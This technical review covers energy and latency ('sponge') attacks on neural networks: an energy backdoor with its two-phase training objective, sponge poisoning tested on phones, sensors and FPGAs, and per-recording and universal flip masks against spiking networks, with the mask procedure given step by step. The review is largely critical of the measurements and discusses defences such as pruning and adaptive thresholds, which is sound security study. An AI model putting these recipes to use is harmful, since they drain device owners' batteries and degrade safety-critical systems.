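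In the first phase, called backdoor injection, the network learns to tell triggered images from clean ones. The attacker gives it an extra class for triggered images, so a network for CIFAR10 has 11 classes instead of 10. Training then looks for weights that

maximise E(triggered) − λ₁ × [L(clean) + L(triggered)] − λ₂ × E(clean)

Here E is the energy the model uses on each group of images, L is the classification loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of accuracy and of low energy use on clean images. Training must raise energy use on images with the trigger and lower it on clean ones, using the same weights. Raising a bias, as SkipSponge does, would increase energy use on both groups. The network can meet both goals only if some units respond to the trigger, and the extra class makes such units more likely to form.

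After this phase, the model assigns triggered images to an extra class, which would reveal the backdoor. In the second phase, called backdoor stealthiness, the attacker deletes that class and fine-tunes the model to give triggered images their correct labels.

The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reports the following simulated energy use per image.

| Network | Images | Clean model (mJ) | Backdoored model, clean images (mJ) | Backdoored model, triggered images (mJ) |
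|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR10 | 50.57 | 50.39 | 50.98 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.86 | 51.46 | 52.15 |
| MobileNet v2 | CIFAR10 | 82.23 | 82.81 | 83.96 |
| MobileNet v2 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.34 | 83.96 | 84.89 |

Within the same backdoored model, the trigger raised energy use by only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent. Compared with a clean model, triggered images used 0.8 to 3.1 per cent more energy.

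The backdoor limited the energy increase to triggered images only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, where the backdoored model used slightly less energy than the clean model on ordinary images. In the other three cases, it used 0.7 to 2.0 per cent more on ordinary images. For MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet, almost two-thirds of the increase appeared without the trigger. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the conflicting energy terms, which may be too hard for a small network to satisfy on a difficult dataset.

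Accuracy followed the same pattern.

| Network | Images | Clean model | Backdoored model, clean images | Backdoored model, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR10 | 94.5% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 72.9% | 68.0% | 66.1% |
| MobileNet v2 | CIFAR10 | 94.4% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| MobileNet v2 | Tiny ImageNet | 72.7% | 69.4% | 60.7% |

On CIFAR10, a customer could easily overlook the loss. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoor cost ResNet-18 almost 5 points even on clean images.

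An attacker who can add a trigger to an input can often replace the whole input, which on ResNet-18 would raise energy use more than the backdoor does. In the same survey, nearly uniform images raised the energy use of an untampered ResNet-18 by 2.2 per cent on CIFAR10 and 3.1 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. On MobileNet, uniform images raised energy use by at most 0.5 per cent, less than the backdoor did. The trigger's main advantage is that the image still shows a recognisable object and the model usually labels it correctly.

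Backdoors can also target networks with early exits. The survey describes EfficFrog, in which the attacker adds a trigger to part of the training data and changes the labels so that the network has low confidence at its early exits on triggered images and runs more layers. The attacker needs only partial control of training, because labels can represent uncertainty.

### Access, effect and visibility

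Gu and colleagues classify energy and latency attacks by what makes the computation use more energy or time, and treat how the attacker causes it separately. In their scheme, sponge poisoning, SkipSponge and the energy backdoor are three ways to deliver the same attack. All three remove zeros, so they have the same upper limit on their effect and work only on a chip that skips zeros. The table compares their results on image classifiers. The figures for the backdoor come from the survey, and the rest come from the teams that introduced the attacks.

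| Attack | Access needed | Energy increase over a clean model | Loss of accuracy on clean images | Energy increase on clean validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge poisoning | Control of training | 12–57% | At most 2.4 points | The full 12–57% |
| SkipSponge | The model's parameters and at most 1% of the data | 1.4–11.8% | 5 points | The full 1.4–11.8% |
| Energy backdoor | Control of training, and a way to put the trigger into inputs | 0.8–3.1% | 0.1–4.9 points | −0.4% to 2.0% |

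The rows are not strictly comparable because the backdoor tests started from models with fewer zeros. Under the same conditions, sponge poisoning raised energy use by only 0.6 to 2.4 per cent, so a better-tuned backdoor on a network with more zeros might have a larger effect.

Measuring energy on clean validation images would reveal strong sponge poisoning, which pushes the energy ratio close to 1. SkipSponge also affects every image, but it raised energy by only 3 per cent on ResNet-18 with CIFAR10. Clean versions of that network from different laboratories can differ by far more. A customer who has the untampered model can still detect the change by running both models through the simulator.

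The same check would miss the backdoor on ResNet-18 with CIFAR10 even if the customer had a clean model for comparison, because the backdoored model uses less energy than the clean one on clean images. Measuring the energy of individual inputs after deployment wouldn't help much either. The clean ResNet-18 had energy ratios from 0.850 to 0.883 across the ordinary CIFAR10 test images, and triggered images on the backdoored model averaged 0.873, which is inside that range. To find the backdoor by measuring energy, a customer would have to include the trigger in the test images, which means guessing what it looks like.

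## Poisoned models on phones, sensors and programmable chips

Cinà and colleagues used a simulated chip that skips zeros to estimate the effect of sponge poisoning. Four later studies applied the attack to other hardware. Wang and colleagues (*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*) and Paul and Kourtellis (*Poster: Sponge ML Model Attacks of Mobile Apps*, 2023) ran poisoned image classifiers on phones. Hasan and colleagues poisoned small networks for wearable sensors. Akram, Meyers and colleagues (*EvoWeight*, 2025) attacked accelerators built on FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips.

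The reported increases range from a few per cent to a factor of four. However, it isn't clear that any of this hardware skips zero activations.

| Study | Device | What ran the model | Software | Source of the energy or power figures | Skips zero activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Phones with Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and Snapdragon 845 chips | Unclear whether CPU or accelerator | Android app | Battery level, Google's Battery Historian, voltage and current readings | Unknown |
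| Paul and Kourtellis | Nexus 5 and Samsung S20 phones | Probably the CPU | TensorFlow Lite, low precision | Battery Historian | Unlikely |
| Hasan and colleagues | Desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | Probably the GPU | PyTorch on Windows | CodeCarbon, an estimation package | No |
| Akram and colleagues | FPGA accelerator | Circuits on the FPGA | Federated learning | Unclear whether measured or estimated | Unclear |

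### Battery use on two generations of phone chip

Wang and colleagues poisoned MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 using CIFAR10 images. They first searched for effective settings with the simulator from the 2020 study. The setting they chose for MobileNetV2 gave the poisoned model an energy ratio of about 0.94. If the clean model's ratio was in the range of the seven networks in the 2020 study, poisoning raised it by 8 to 32 per cent. A stronger setting raised the ratio to about 0.98 but reduced accuracy.

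The researchers then installed the models on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, Qualcomm's latest processor at the time, and one with the older Snapdragon 845, which can accelerate only some types of model. In each run, an app classified test images continuously for about 30 to 40 minutes. The phone started with a full battery and was in flight mode, with the screen at its dimmest and all other programs closed.

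The table shows the strongest setting tested on the phones for each network. The energy columns multiply the average power that Wang and colleagues report by the run time. (They label the power as milliwatts, but the numbers are microwatts.)

| Chip | Network | Battery used, clean | Battery used, poisoned | Energy, clean (kJ) | Energy, poisoned (kJ) | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
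| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 16% | 21% | 15.9 | 16.3 | +2.3% |
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% | 12.7 | 12.7 | −0.4% |
| 845 | MobileNetV3 | 16% | 18% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0% |
| 845 | MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% | 5.4 | 5.4 | +0.2% |

Based on battery level, the attack raised energy use by 25 to 31 per cent on the newer chip and 12 to 14 per cent on the older one. Wang and colleagues conclude that chips with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable. The voltage and current readings contradict this, because they show almost no change on either chip.

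The battery level is probably less reliable than the current readings. During the clean MobileNetV3 run on the 8 Gen 1, the current readings add up to about 1,040 milliamp-hours, or 23 per cent of the phone's 4,600 milliamp-hour battery, but the displayed level fell by only 16 points. During the poisoned run, the readings add up to about 1,080 milliamp-hours, only 4 per cent more, but the level fell by 21 points. This could happen if the phone kept showing 100 per cent for a while after leaving the charger. Wang and colleagues also report only one figure for each setting, so readers can't tell how much the level varies between identical runs.

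Heat also complicates the comparison. After the first ten passes through the test images, the 8 Gen 1 drew 12 per cent more power with the poisoned MobileNetV3 than with the clean one, but finished the remaining passes 9 per cent sooner. An attack that adds work should make the phone slower, so a more likely explanation is that the phone was cooler during the poisoned run and throttled less.

The first ten passes are a fairer test because the phone had not yet heated up. On the 8 Gen 1, the strongest settings raised energy use in this period by about 4 per cent for both networks. This could be a small real effect, but the poisoned MobileNetV3 used less energy than the clean one at an intermediate setting.

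The evidence that the phones skip zeros is also indirect. Wang and colleagues cite Samsung's Exynos 9820, whose neural processor performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a network with no zero weights and 11.5 trillion when 75 per cent of the weights are zero. They didn't test this chip, and the figures are for zeros in the weights, whereas sponge poisoning removes zeros from the activations. They describe their own test hardware as a CPU with built-in accelerators, but elsewhere write that it had no extra accelerators.

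### Larger increases on an older phone

Paul and Kourtellis found the opposite pattern and conclude that the attack works better on low-end devices. Their poisoned models took 13 per cent longer on average and drained the battery 15 per cent faster. The effect was clearly larger on the Nexus 5, a phone from 2013, than on the high-end S20, and it was smallest for MobileNetV2 on the S20.

The researchers trained clean and poisoned versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, converted them to a low-precision format and classified at least 2,000 images per run. They repeated each set-up 20 times with the phone fully charged and the display off.

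However, zero-skipping probably does not explain the result. TensorFlow Lite runs models on the CPU unless the developer selects an accelerator, and Paul and Kourtellis mention none. The Nexus 5 predates neural accelerators in phones. Low precision should also weaken the attack by rounding small activations to zero. CPU and memory use did not differ significantly, so the 13 per cent delay has no obvious cause.

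The battery figure may not be independent evidence either. Wang and colleagues explain that Android cannot measure the energy each app uses, so it estimates the amount from how long the app uses components such as the processor. If an app runs 13 per cent longer, its estimated energy use rises by about the same amount, regardless of how much energy the battery actually supplies. Paul and Kourtellis don't say whether they used this estimate or the phone's total drain.

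The attacker is also unusually powerful. A malicious app gains root access, meaning full control of the phone's operating system, and either replaces the victim's model or makes the victim's app train a poisoned one. Someone with this much control could drain the battery more easily by running useless calculations in the background, although a poisoned model would be harder to notice.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write in their survey that sponge attacks can effectively drain a phone's battery, but one of the two works they cite, by Cinà and colleagues, contains only simulations. The two phone studies provide better evidence, but their results differ on which phones are vulnerable, and neither links the extra energy use to lost zeros.

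### A fourfold overhead in sensing models

Hasan and colleagues trained their activity-recognition networks on UCI HAR and MotionSense, two public datasets of smartphone motion-sensor recordings. They applied sponge poisoning to 10 or 100 per cent of the training data, with settings similar to those used for images. Accuracy dropped noticeably at 10 per cent and recovered as the share increased.

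Gu and colleagues report a fourfold overhead for these models, which pruning cut to about 1.3 times. The fourfold figure is far above the largest increase in the image studies, 1.57 times. Even on a zero-skipping chip, a fourfold overhead would require a clean energy ratio of 0.25 or less, and the lowest ratio that Cinà and colleagues found was 0.63.

A small sensing network with fully connected layers could in principle have such a low ratio, because a zero-skipping chip could avoid reading weights as well as multiplying by them, as it could in a language model. But the desktop computer in these tests doesn't skip zeros, so this can't explain the increase.

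The measuring method is a more likely cause. CodeCarbon estimates the energy use of a whole program, and a fast desktop GPU runs a small network so quickly that some readings were close to zero. If a clean run registers one unit of energy and a background task adds three units to the poisoned run, the ratio is 4 even though the model uses no more energy than before. Gu and colleagues themselves warn that a large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline and recommend also reporting the absolute values. Hasan and colleagues describe the energy differences between their models as "marginal", which also fits poorly with a fourfold increase.

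### What pruning can limit

Pruning limits the damage because an attacker can't activate a unit that no longer exists. If two neighbouring layers have 100 units each, 10,000 weights connect them. Removing 10 units from each layer leaves 90 × 90 = 8,100 weights, so the network performs 19 per cent fewer multiplications between them even if every remaining unit is active. Removing half the units from each layer leaves a quarter of the weights. Pruning saves energy on any processor if the developer rebuilds the network with smaller layers.

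Pruning can leave the poison in the remaining units. Suppose a clean network uses 60 millijoules and a fully active one uses 100. If pruning removes 19 per cent of the work from both, they use about 49 and 81 millijoules. The poisoned network still uses 1.67 times as much energy as the pruned clean network, the same ratio as before pruning, and more than the original clean network. To reduce the ratio, pruning would have to remove the units that the attack activated and spare the others.

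Removing individual weights leaves the layers the same size, so any saving depends on hardware or software that skips zero weights. But Hasan and colleagues found that this method reduced running time more consistently than removing whole units. This is the opposite of what one would expect on a desktop GPU with standard routines, and is another reason to doubt the measurements.

The sharp fall in energy use after removing a tenth of the units may be partly due to the order of the tests, since the first run on a GPU often includes start-up work. Fine-pruning also did little to repair most of the sponge-poisoned image classifiers that te Lintelo and colleagues tested. Pruning is still worthwhile on a small device because it lowers the maximum energy use, but it does not reliably repair a poisoned model.

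### Raising an FPGA's power through shared updates

*EvoWeight* studies federated learning in which participants add random noise to their updates, so that nobody can infer individual records, and encrypt the updates before sending them to the server that combines them. These protections also make a malicious participant harder to notice. Akram and colleagues show that such a participant can send crafted updates that raise the power consumption of everyone else's accelerators without reducing the model's accuracy.

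The attack uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce the malicious updates, much as a genetic algorithm produced the sponge texts, so it doesn't need the gradient used in sponge poisoning. Meyers outlines this method in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*.

Power rose by up to 17.41 per cent, inference time by 2.31 per cent and total run time by 4.99 per cent, while throughput fell by 4.75 per cent. The last two figures measure the same slowdown, since 1/(1 − 0.0475) is 1.0499. If the largest increases in power and inference time occurred together, each inference used about 20 per cent more energy.

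The attack still increased power use in nearly every round of training, by up to 15.4 per cent, even when both the server and the participants fine-tuned the model. This is stronger evidence for the federated scenario than the original sponge poisoning experiments, which involved no server.

Power was much higher, but speed was almost unchanged. A chip that skips whole cycles for zeros would have slowed down noticeably, so the result better fits a chip with gating. It would also fit a chip that multiplies by every value, if the new weights made more of its circuits switch.

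Switching is a plausible cause because an FPGA's power use depends closely on the data. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reconstructed private images and sounds from the small voltage changes a network causes as it processes them. *EvoWeight* may therefore work on accelerators that don't skip zeros, which would make it less dependent on specialized chips than ordinary sponge poisoning.

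Akram and colleagues warn that the extra power could overheat a device, crash it or shorten its life. Whether a 17 per cent increase does any of this depends on the cooling and on how close the device already runs to its limits. If the power figures come from design software rather than a sensor, they may leave out other parts of the board.

### From energy use to battery life

A model's energy use affects the battery only in proportion to its share of the device's total consumption. Suppose inference takes a share s of the device's average power, and its energy rises g times while everything else stays the same. Consumption becomes (1 − s) + sg times the original, so battery life falls to

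1 / (1 + s(g − 1))

of its former length. With s = 0.3 and g = 1.5, the battery lasts 87 per cent as long, or about 21 hours instead of 24. The table applies the formula to some of the increases reported so far.

| Energy increase g | Example | s = 0.05 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | Optimised sponge image, simulated | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| 1.15 | Average from Paul and Kourtellis | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
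| 1.57 | Strongest sponge poisoning, simulated | 97.2% | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| 4 | Sensing models, as Gu and colleagues report | 87.0% | 52.6% | 27.0% |

To halve the battery life, an attacker needs g = 1 + 1/s. This is 4.3 at s = 0.3 and 2 even at s = 1, which is above the maximum for every image classifier in the simulations. Poisoning these classifiers can therefore shorten battery life considerably, but can't halve it.

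Most devices also spend little of their time on inference. One of the FPGA accelerators for heart monitoring in Akram's *Cardio-AI-ReAccel* responds in 18.4 microseconds. If it classified one heartbeat per second, it would work about 0.002 per cent of the time, and the sensor, the radio and leakage in the idle chip would probably use most of the energy. In the phone tests, by contrast, the app ran continuously and the screen was dim or off, so s was close to 1. A user who opens a camera app for ten minutes a day would notice a much smaller effect.

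The formula assumes that the device performs the same number of inferences as before. If each inference takes longer, a program that runs continuously performs fewer of them, and battery life then depends on the increase in power instead of the increase in energy per inference. For *EvoWeight*, the relevant increase would be about 17 per cent instead of 20.

### When a delay becomes a failure

A delay has a similar dependence on the rest of the system. Gu and colleagues consider a pipeline that normally takes a time T and has to finish by a deadline D. If one stage takes a share f of the time and an attack makes it A times as slow, the whole pipeline becomes 1 + f(A − 1) times as slow. It misses the deadline only if

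A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a camera system takes 25 milliseconds to process each frame, its classifier accounts for 60 per cent of that time, and the deadline is 33 milliseconds. The system would miss the deadline only if the classifier took more than 1.53 times as long. The 13 per cent delay that Paul and Kourtellis report would raise the total to 27 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline. If the system normally took 32 milliseconds, with the classifier still accounting for 60 per cent, the same delay would raise the total to 34.5 milliseconds and every frame would be late.

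Larger attacks on camera software slow the whole pipeline by a smaller factor than the stage they target. SlowTrack, which floods an object tracker with false detections, made the tracking stage take 454 times as long on average, but the whole pipeline only 28 times as long. By the formula, tracking normally took about 6 per cent of the pipeline's time. In tests of a related attack, TrackFlood, a small change to the images slowed a pipeline by up to 47 per cent, but the pipeline missed none of its 33-millisecond deadlines. A much stronger change made the pipeline take up to 13.5 times as long, and every frame was late.

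Delays can also accumulate. If a device is busy 95 per cent of the time and a poisoned model makes each inference 13 per cent slower, work arrives faster than the device can finish it. With an unlimited queue, the device would be more than four minutes behind after an hour. Sponge poisoning is well suited to causing such a backlog because it affects every input. Most real-time systems would instead drop old frames to stay up to date, and would therefore miss some of what the camera recorded.

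An existing time limit stops the delay from growing, but the system then loses a result or has to refuse a request. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a chain of models in which the defences either let throughput collapse or discarded 96.7 per cent of the data.

The outcome depends on what the system does with a late or missing result. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack led to crashes in about 95 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. A car programmed to stop safely when its perception falls behind might avoid the crash but would still be unable to drive. A delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference to a wearable that counts steps, so an attacker can realistically harm only its battery.

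## Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units loosely imitate nerve cells. Each unit is silent most of the time and occasionally emits a spike, a signal that is either present or absent. The chips do almost no work until a spike arrives, so an attacker who adds spikes also increases energy use. Phones and FPGA accelerators, by contrast, may not skip zero activations at all. In July 2026, Raptis and Stratigopoulos reported in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* that altered inputs made spiking networks do up to 2.6 times as much work. No attack that reduces the zeros in an ordinary image classifier has come close to that increase.

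### From spikes to energy

A spiking network processes its input over a series of time steps. Each neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write as

V_i(t) = α × V_i(t − 1) + Σ_j W_ij × O_j(t)

Here V_i(t) is the potential of neuron i at step t, and α is a leak factor that makes the potential fade. W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and O_j(t) is 1 if neuron j fires at that step and 0 otherwise. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to every neuron it connects to, and its potential drops by the threshold's value.

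Suppose a neuron has a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 1, and one input of strength 0.4. If spikes arrive at steps 1 and 3, the potential goes from 0.4 to 0.36 to 0.72, and the neuron does not fire. With an extra spike at step 2, the potential goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires. One extra input spike can therefore make a neuron fire, which may cause more spikes in the next layer.

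A synaptic operation, or SynOp, is the work done when one spike reaches one receiving neuron. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate energy as

energy = e × Σ_n (spikes of neuron n × outgoing connections of neuron n)

where e is the energy per synaptic operation, 23.6 picojoules on Intel's Loihi 1 research chip. If one neuron fires 10 times and has 100 connections, and another fires 50 times and has 10, they cause 1,500 synaptic operations, or 35.4 nanojoules. An attack that doubles the second neuron's spikes raises the total number of spikes by 83 per cent but energy by only 33 per cent.

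The energy advantage of a spiking network depends on how rarely it fires. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) assigns 4.6 picojoules to a multiplication plus an addition, and 0.9 to an addition alone, which is all a spike needs. By these figures, a spiking ResNet for CIFAR10 used 12.6 times less energy than the ordinary version. A spiking VGG16 for ImageNet needed 2.9 times as many operations as the ordinary version, so it used only 1.8 times less energy. An attack that multiplied the spiking VGG16's operations by 1.8 would cancel that advantage. These figures are rough because they leave out data movement and chip design.

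Energy use peaks when every neuron fires at every step. If the neurons normally fire at 5 per cent of steps, an attack can increase the number of spikes by a factor of at most 20. The corresponding ratio for the image classifiers in the 2020 study was 1.15 to 1.41.

### SpikeAttack on ordinary images

The earlier attack of this kind is SpikeAttack, which Krithivasan, Sen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency attacks on spiking neural networks*, tested on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. A photograph contains no spikes, so the network first converts each pixel into a random series of them, with more spikes for brighter pixels. SpikeAttack searches for a small change to the photograph that

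maximises (all spikes in the network) − λ × (label loss)

The label loss again protects the prediction, and a separate limit keeps the pixel changes small. The altered images made the network produce 1.7 to 2.5 times as many spikes and use 1.4 to 2.2 times as much energy, and it kept its original prediction for more than about 95 per cent of them.

Energy rose less than the number of spikes, which suggests that part of the energy doesn't depend on spikes. If the lower ends of the two ranges come from one network and the upper ends from another, 57 to 80 per cent of the normal energy grew in proportion to the spikes.

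SpikeAttack can also slow a chip down. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain that the time per input depends mostly on how often the chip fetches connection strengths and membrane potentials from memory, and that each additional spike requires more fetches.

### Altering recordings made of zeros and ones

Spiking chips are most useful with sensors that already produce events. An event camera reports only the pixels whose brightness has just changed. Its output is a grid of zeros and ones for each time step, so an attacker can only flip values between 0 and 1 and can't make a pixel slightly brighter the way SpikeAttack does. The natural measure of the change is the number of flips.

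Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked networks trained on three datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Length | Time steps | Positions in one input | Test recordings | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | Handwritten digits filmed by a moving event camera | 0.3 s | 300 | 693,600 | 10,000 | 98.2% |
| SHD | Spoken digits, converted by a software model of the inner ear | About 1 s | 250 | 175,000 | 2,264 | 76.2% |
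| IBM DVS Gesture | Hand and arm gestures filmed by an event camera | 1.45 s | 1,450 | 47,513,600 | 264 | 86.7% |

Their stronger attack computes a separate alteration for every recording. A gradient search can't adjust a value that is only ever 0 or 1, so the program gives each position an adjustable score for how strongly it should flip. It rounds the result to zeros and ones, runs the network, and calculates gradients as if the rounding had not happened. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

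- Σ max(0, T − spikes of neuron n), where T is the number of time steps. A neuron that fires 20 times in 300 steps adds 280, and one that fires at every step adds nothing.
- 1 / (z + 10⁻⁷), where z is the number of spikes from the output neuron for the original prediction. This term rewards extra spikes for that class throughout the search, not only when the prediction is about to change.
- The variance of the change to the input, which discourages flips. There is no fixed limit on their number.

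| Dataset | Flips per recording | Spikes | Synaptic operations | Predictions kept | Accuracy under attack | Search time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 5,494 (0.8%) | 1.87× | 1.50× | 99.5% | 97.7% | 4.6 s |
| SHD | 2,167 (1.2%) | 1.80× | 1.61× | 99.9% | 76.1% | 1.1 s |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 54,569 (0.1%) | 2.46× | 2.60× | 98.5% | 85.2% | 240.8 s |

The search treats all neurons alike, regardless of how many connections they have. This may be why synaptic operations rose much less than spikes on NMNIST. An attacker who favored well-connected neurons could probably waste more energy with the same number of flips.

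The percentages in the second column make the alterations look smaller than they are, because nearly all positions in a normal recording are empty. If a recording contained 5,000 events and most of the flips added new ones, 5,494 flips would roughly double the number of events. A program that monitors the event rate might detect this even if a person viewing the recording did not.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also wanted the attack to cause no visible delay. They recorded the first time step at which the network's running prediction matched its final one. This came 32 steps earlier than normal on NMNIST, 26 steps earlier on SHD and 6 steps later on the gestures. However, they counted steps in the model and didn't measure time on a chip. If extra spikes make each step take longer, as the analysis behind SpikeAttack suggests, the device could still respond late.

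### One mask for every recording

The per-recording attack is hard to use on a live sensor. For a 1.45-second gesture, the search took about four minutes on an Nvidia A100. On SHD, it took about as long as the recording itself, but the search can't start until the recording is complete, so the altered version would still arrive late.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore designed a second attack that computes one pattern of flips in advance and applies it to everything the sensor records. They call it a universal sponge attack. It works as follows:

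1. Take 10 training recordings from each class, between 100 and 200 in total.
2. For each recording, calculate how a change at each position would affect the first term of the search, the one that rewards extra spikes.
3. Average these gradients over all the recordings.
4. Draw the flips at random, with a low basic probability that rises where the average gradient favours a flip.
5. Apply the resulting mask to every new recording. A 1 in the mask reverses the value at that position, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

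Steps 1 to 4 take about a minute, and step 5 takes at most a few microseconds per recording. The calculation leaves out the original predictions because they differ between recordings, and their gradients would mostly cancel out.

| Dataset | Flips in the mask | Spikes | Synaptic operations | Predictions kept | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 2,936 | 1.39× | 1.19× | 91% | 98.2% | 90.2% |
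| SHD | 304 | 1.33× | 1.24× | 73% | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 30,465 | 1.05× | 1.09× | 89% | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The mask is much weaker than the per-recording attack. Raptis and Stratigopoulos write that it achieves 43 to 74 per cent of the per-recording attack's spike inflation, but these percentages compare total spikes, including those that occur without any attack. By their energy estimates, the mask wastes about 40 per cent as much energy as the per-recording attack on NMNIST and SHD, and only 6 per cent as much on the gestures.

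The mask is also partly random. If the random draw takes its usual form, the basic probability alone would produce about 1,700 of the 2,936 flips on NMNIST, but only about 100 of the 30,465 on the gesture data. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report no test of a purely random mask with the same number of flips, so it isn't clear how much the gradients contribute on NMNIST.

They nevertheless consider the mask the more realistic threat, because the attacker only has to install it once. A tampered camera driver could apply it without noticeable delay and keep wasting energy for as long as the device runs. However, the loss of accuracy makes the attack easier to discover. On NMNIST, the error rate rises from 1.8 to 9.8 per cent. Anyone testing the device on examples with known answers would notice this, but a user in the field might not, because they have no correct answers for comparison.

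Raptis and Stratigopoulos also suggest physical versions, such as a fixed light in front of the camera or a constant sound near a microphone, but their experiments don't include them. These would be harder to build than a tampered driver. An event camera doesn't register a steady light, so the light would have to flicker, matching the mask's pattern to the millisecond and staying synchronized with the start of each recording. Light also can't reliably delete events, as the mask does, although it can add them.

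Both attacks require the network's weights. The tests don't show whether a mask made for one network also works on another.

A fixed mask flips the same positions every time, so an operator who averaged a few hundred recordings would probably see isolated positions that are active far too often. Raptis and Stratigopoulos leave defences to future work, suggesting input monitoring and training networks to fire less. Gu and colleagues generally favour limiting the work that enters a resource-intensive stage, which here could mean capping incoming events. But the cap would have to be very close to the normal event count to stop a mask with only 304 flips.

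An attacker can also change the chip's memory instead of the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe the EOS attack, which flips a few bits in the stored firing thresholds to lower them, so neurons fire more readily on every input.

### From operations to joules

The table converts the synaptic operations into energy per recording on Loihi 1.

| Dataset | Normal | Per-recording attack | Fixed mask |
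|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 3.40 mJ | 5.06 mJ | 4.04 mJ |
| SHD | 0.059 mJ | 0.093 mJ | 0.073 mJ |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 8.98 mJ | 22.22 mJ | 9.79 mJ |

For a normal gesture, 8.98 millijoules divided by 23.6 picojoules gives about 380 million synaptic operations. The stronger attack adds about 560 million. (The energy ratio here is 2.47 instead of 2.60 because it compares averages, whereas 2.60 is the average of the ratios for single recordings.)

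The mask adds 0.808 millijoules per gesture. At one gesture per second, that is an average of only 0.8 milliwatts, though Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe it as meaningful battery drain. It adds up to 70 joules a day and 25.5 kilojoules, or about 7 watt-hours, a year. If the whole device, including its camera and radio, drew 100 milliwatts, of which synaptic operations accounted for 9 milliwatts, the mask would shorten battery life by less than 1 per cent. The per-recording attack would shorten it by about 12 per cent, if the attacker could run it fast enough.

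All these energy figures are estimates. Raptis and Stratigopoulos counted operations in software and did not run the attacked networks on a Loihi chip. Their formula leaves out static power and the energy used to update membrane potentials. Both add to energy use with and without an attack, so including them would lower the ratios, but it would have less effect on the number of joules the attack adds. If only 57 to 80 per cent of the normal energy grew with the spikes, as the SpikeAttack results suggest, 2.6 times the synaptic operations would mean 1.9 to 2.3 times the energy.

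As written, the formula also errs in the other direction, because it counts only spikes from the network's own neurons. Sensor events trigger operations in the first layer too, and the attack adds thousands of these events.

### Measurements on a commercial chip

Measurements from a different neuromorphic chip partly test the assumption that energy use rises and falls with activity. In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) used a spiking network on BrainChip's Akida AKD1000 to detect faults in simulated data from a lunar rover, and read the board's power sensors 1,000 times a second. Kaczmarek added three defences against misclassification one after another, and each changed how much the network fired.

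| Configuration | Activity relative to the first row | Energy per inference |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.00 | 48.2 ± 1.5 µJ |
| With a new input encoding | 1.08 | 51.4 ± 1.8 µJ |
| With adaptive thresholds as well | 1.02 | 49.8 ± 1.6 µJ |
| With restricted learning as well | 0.94 | 45.1 ± 0.9 µJ |

Energy rose and fell with activity, and Kaczmarek reports a correlation above 0.95. A straight line through the four points gives

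energy ≈ 2.5 µJ + 45.7 µJ × activity

so the energy was almost proportional to the activity, with only about 5 per cent left over at zero activity. This supports the formula that Raptis and Stratigopoulos use.

The support is limited, however, because activity varied by only 14 percentage points, whereas the attacks more than double it. With only four data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 18 to 73 microjoules, so doubling the activity could raise energy by 38 to 151 per cent. The defences also changed other things besides the number of spikes, and Kaczmarek did not test an attack designed to waste energy.

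The figures probably exclude idle power too. Kaczmarek describes subtracting an idle baseline to get "dynamic" energy, but doesn't say whether the energies in the table are dynamic or total. Using 48.2 microjoules over 1.1 milliseconds is an average power of 44 milliwatts, which seems low for a chip with its memory and interfaces. If idle power is missing, total energy would follow activity less closely than the line suggests.

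Adaptive thresholds might also help against sponge attacks. A neuron's threshold rises each time it fires and then slowly returns to normal, so a neuron that an attacker keeps triggering becomes harder to trigger. In Kaczmarek's test, adding adaptive thresholds reduced activity from 1.08 to 1.02 without lowering accuracy on normal data.

### Universal masks for ordinary networks

Raptis and Stratigopoulos argue that a universal mask is hard to make for an ordinary, dense network. If the network performs the same multiplications for every input, no mask can add any. Earlier universal attacks added work elsewhere. Phantom Sponges slowed the filtering of boxes after the network has run, and DeepSloth kept inputs from leaving a network at its early exits. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also say that Phantom Sponges first tried to increase the work of the forward pass itself, in the object detector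 YOLO, and failed.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that object detectors handle complex scenes and often have few zeros left to remove. Many versions of YOLO also use activation functions that produce almost no exact zeros. The failure is therefore weak evidence about classifiers that use ReLU.

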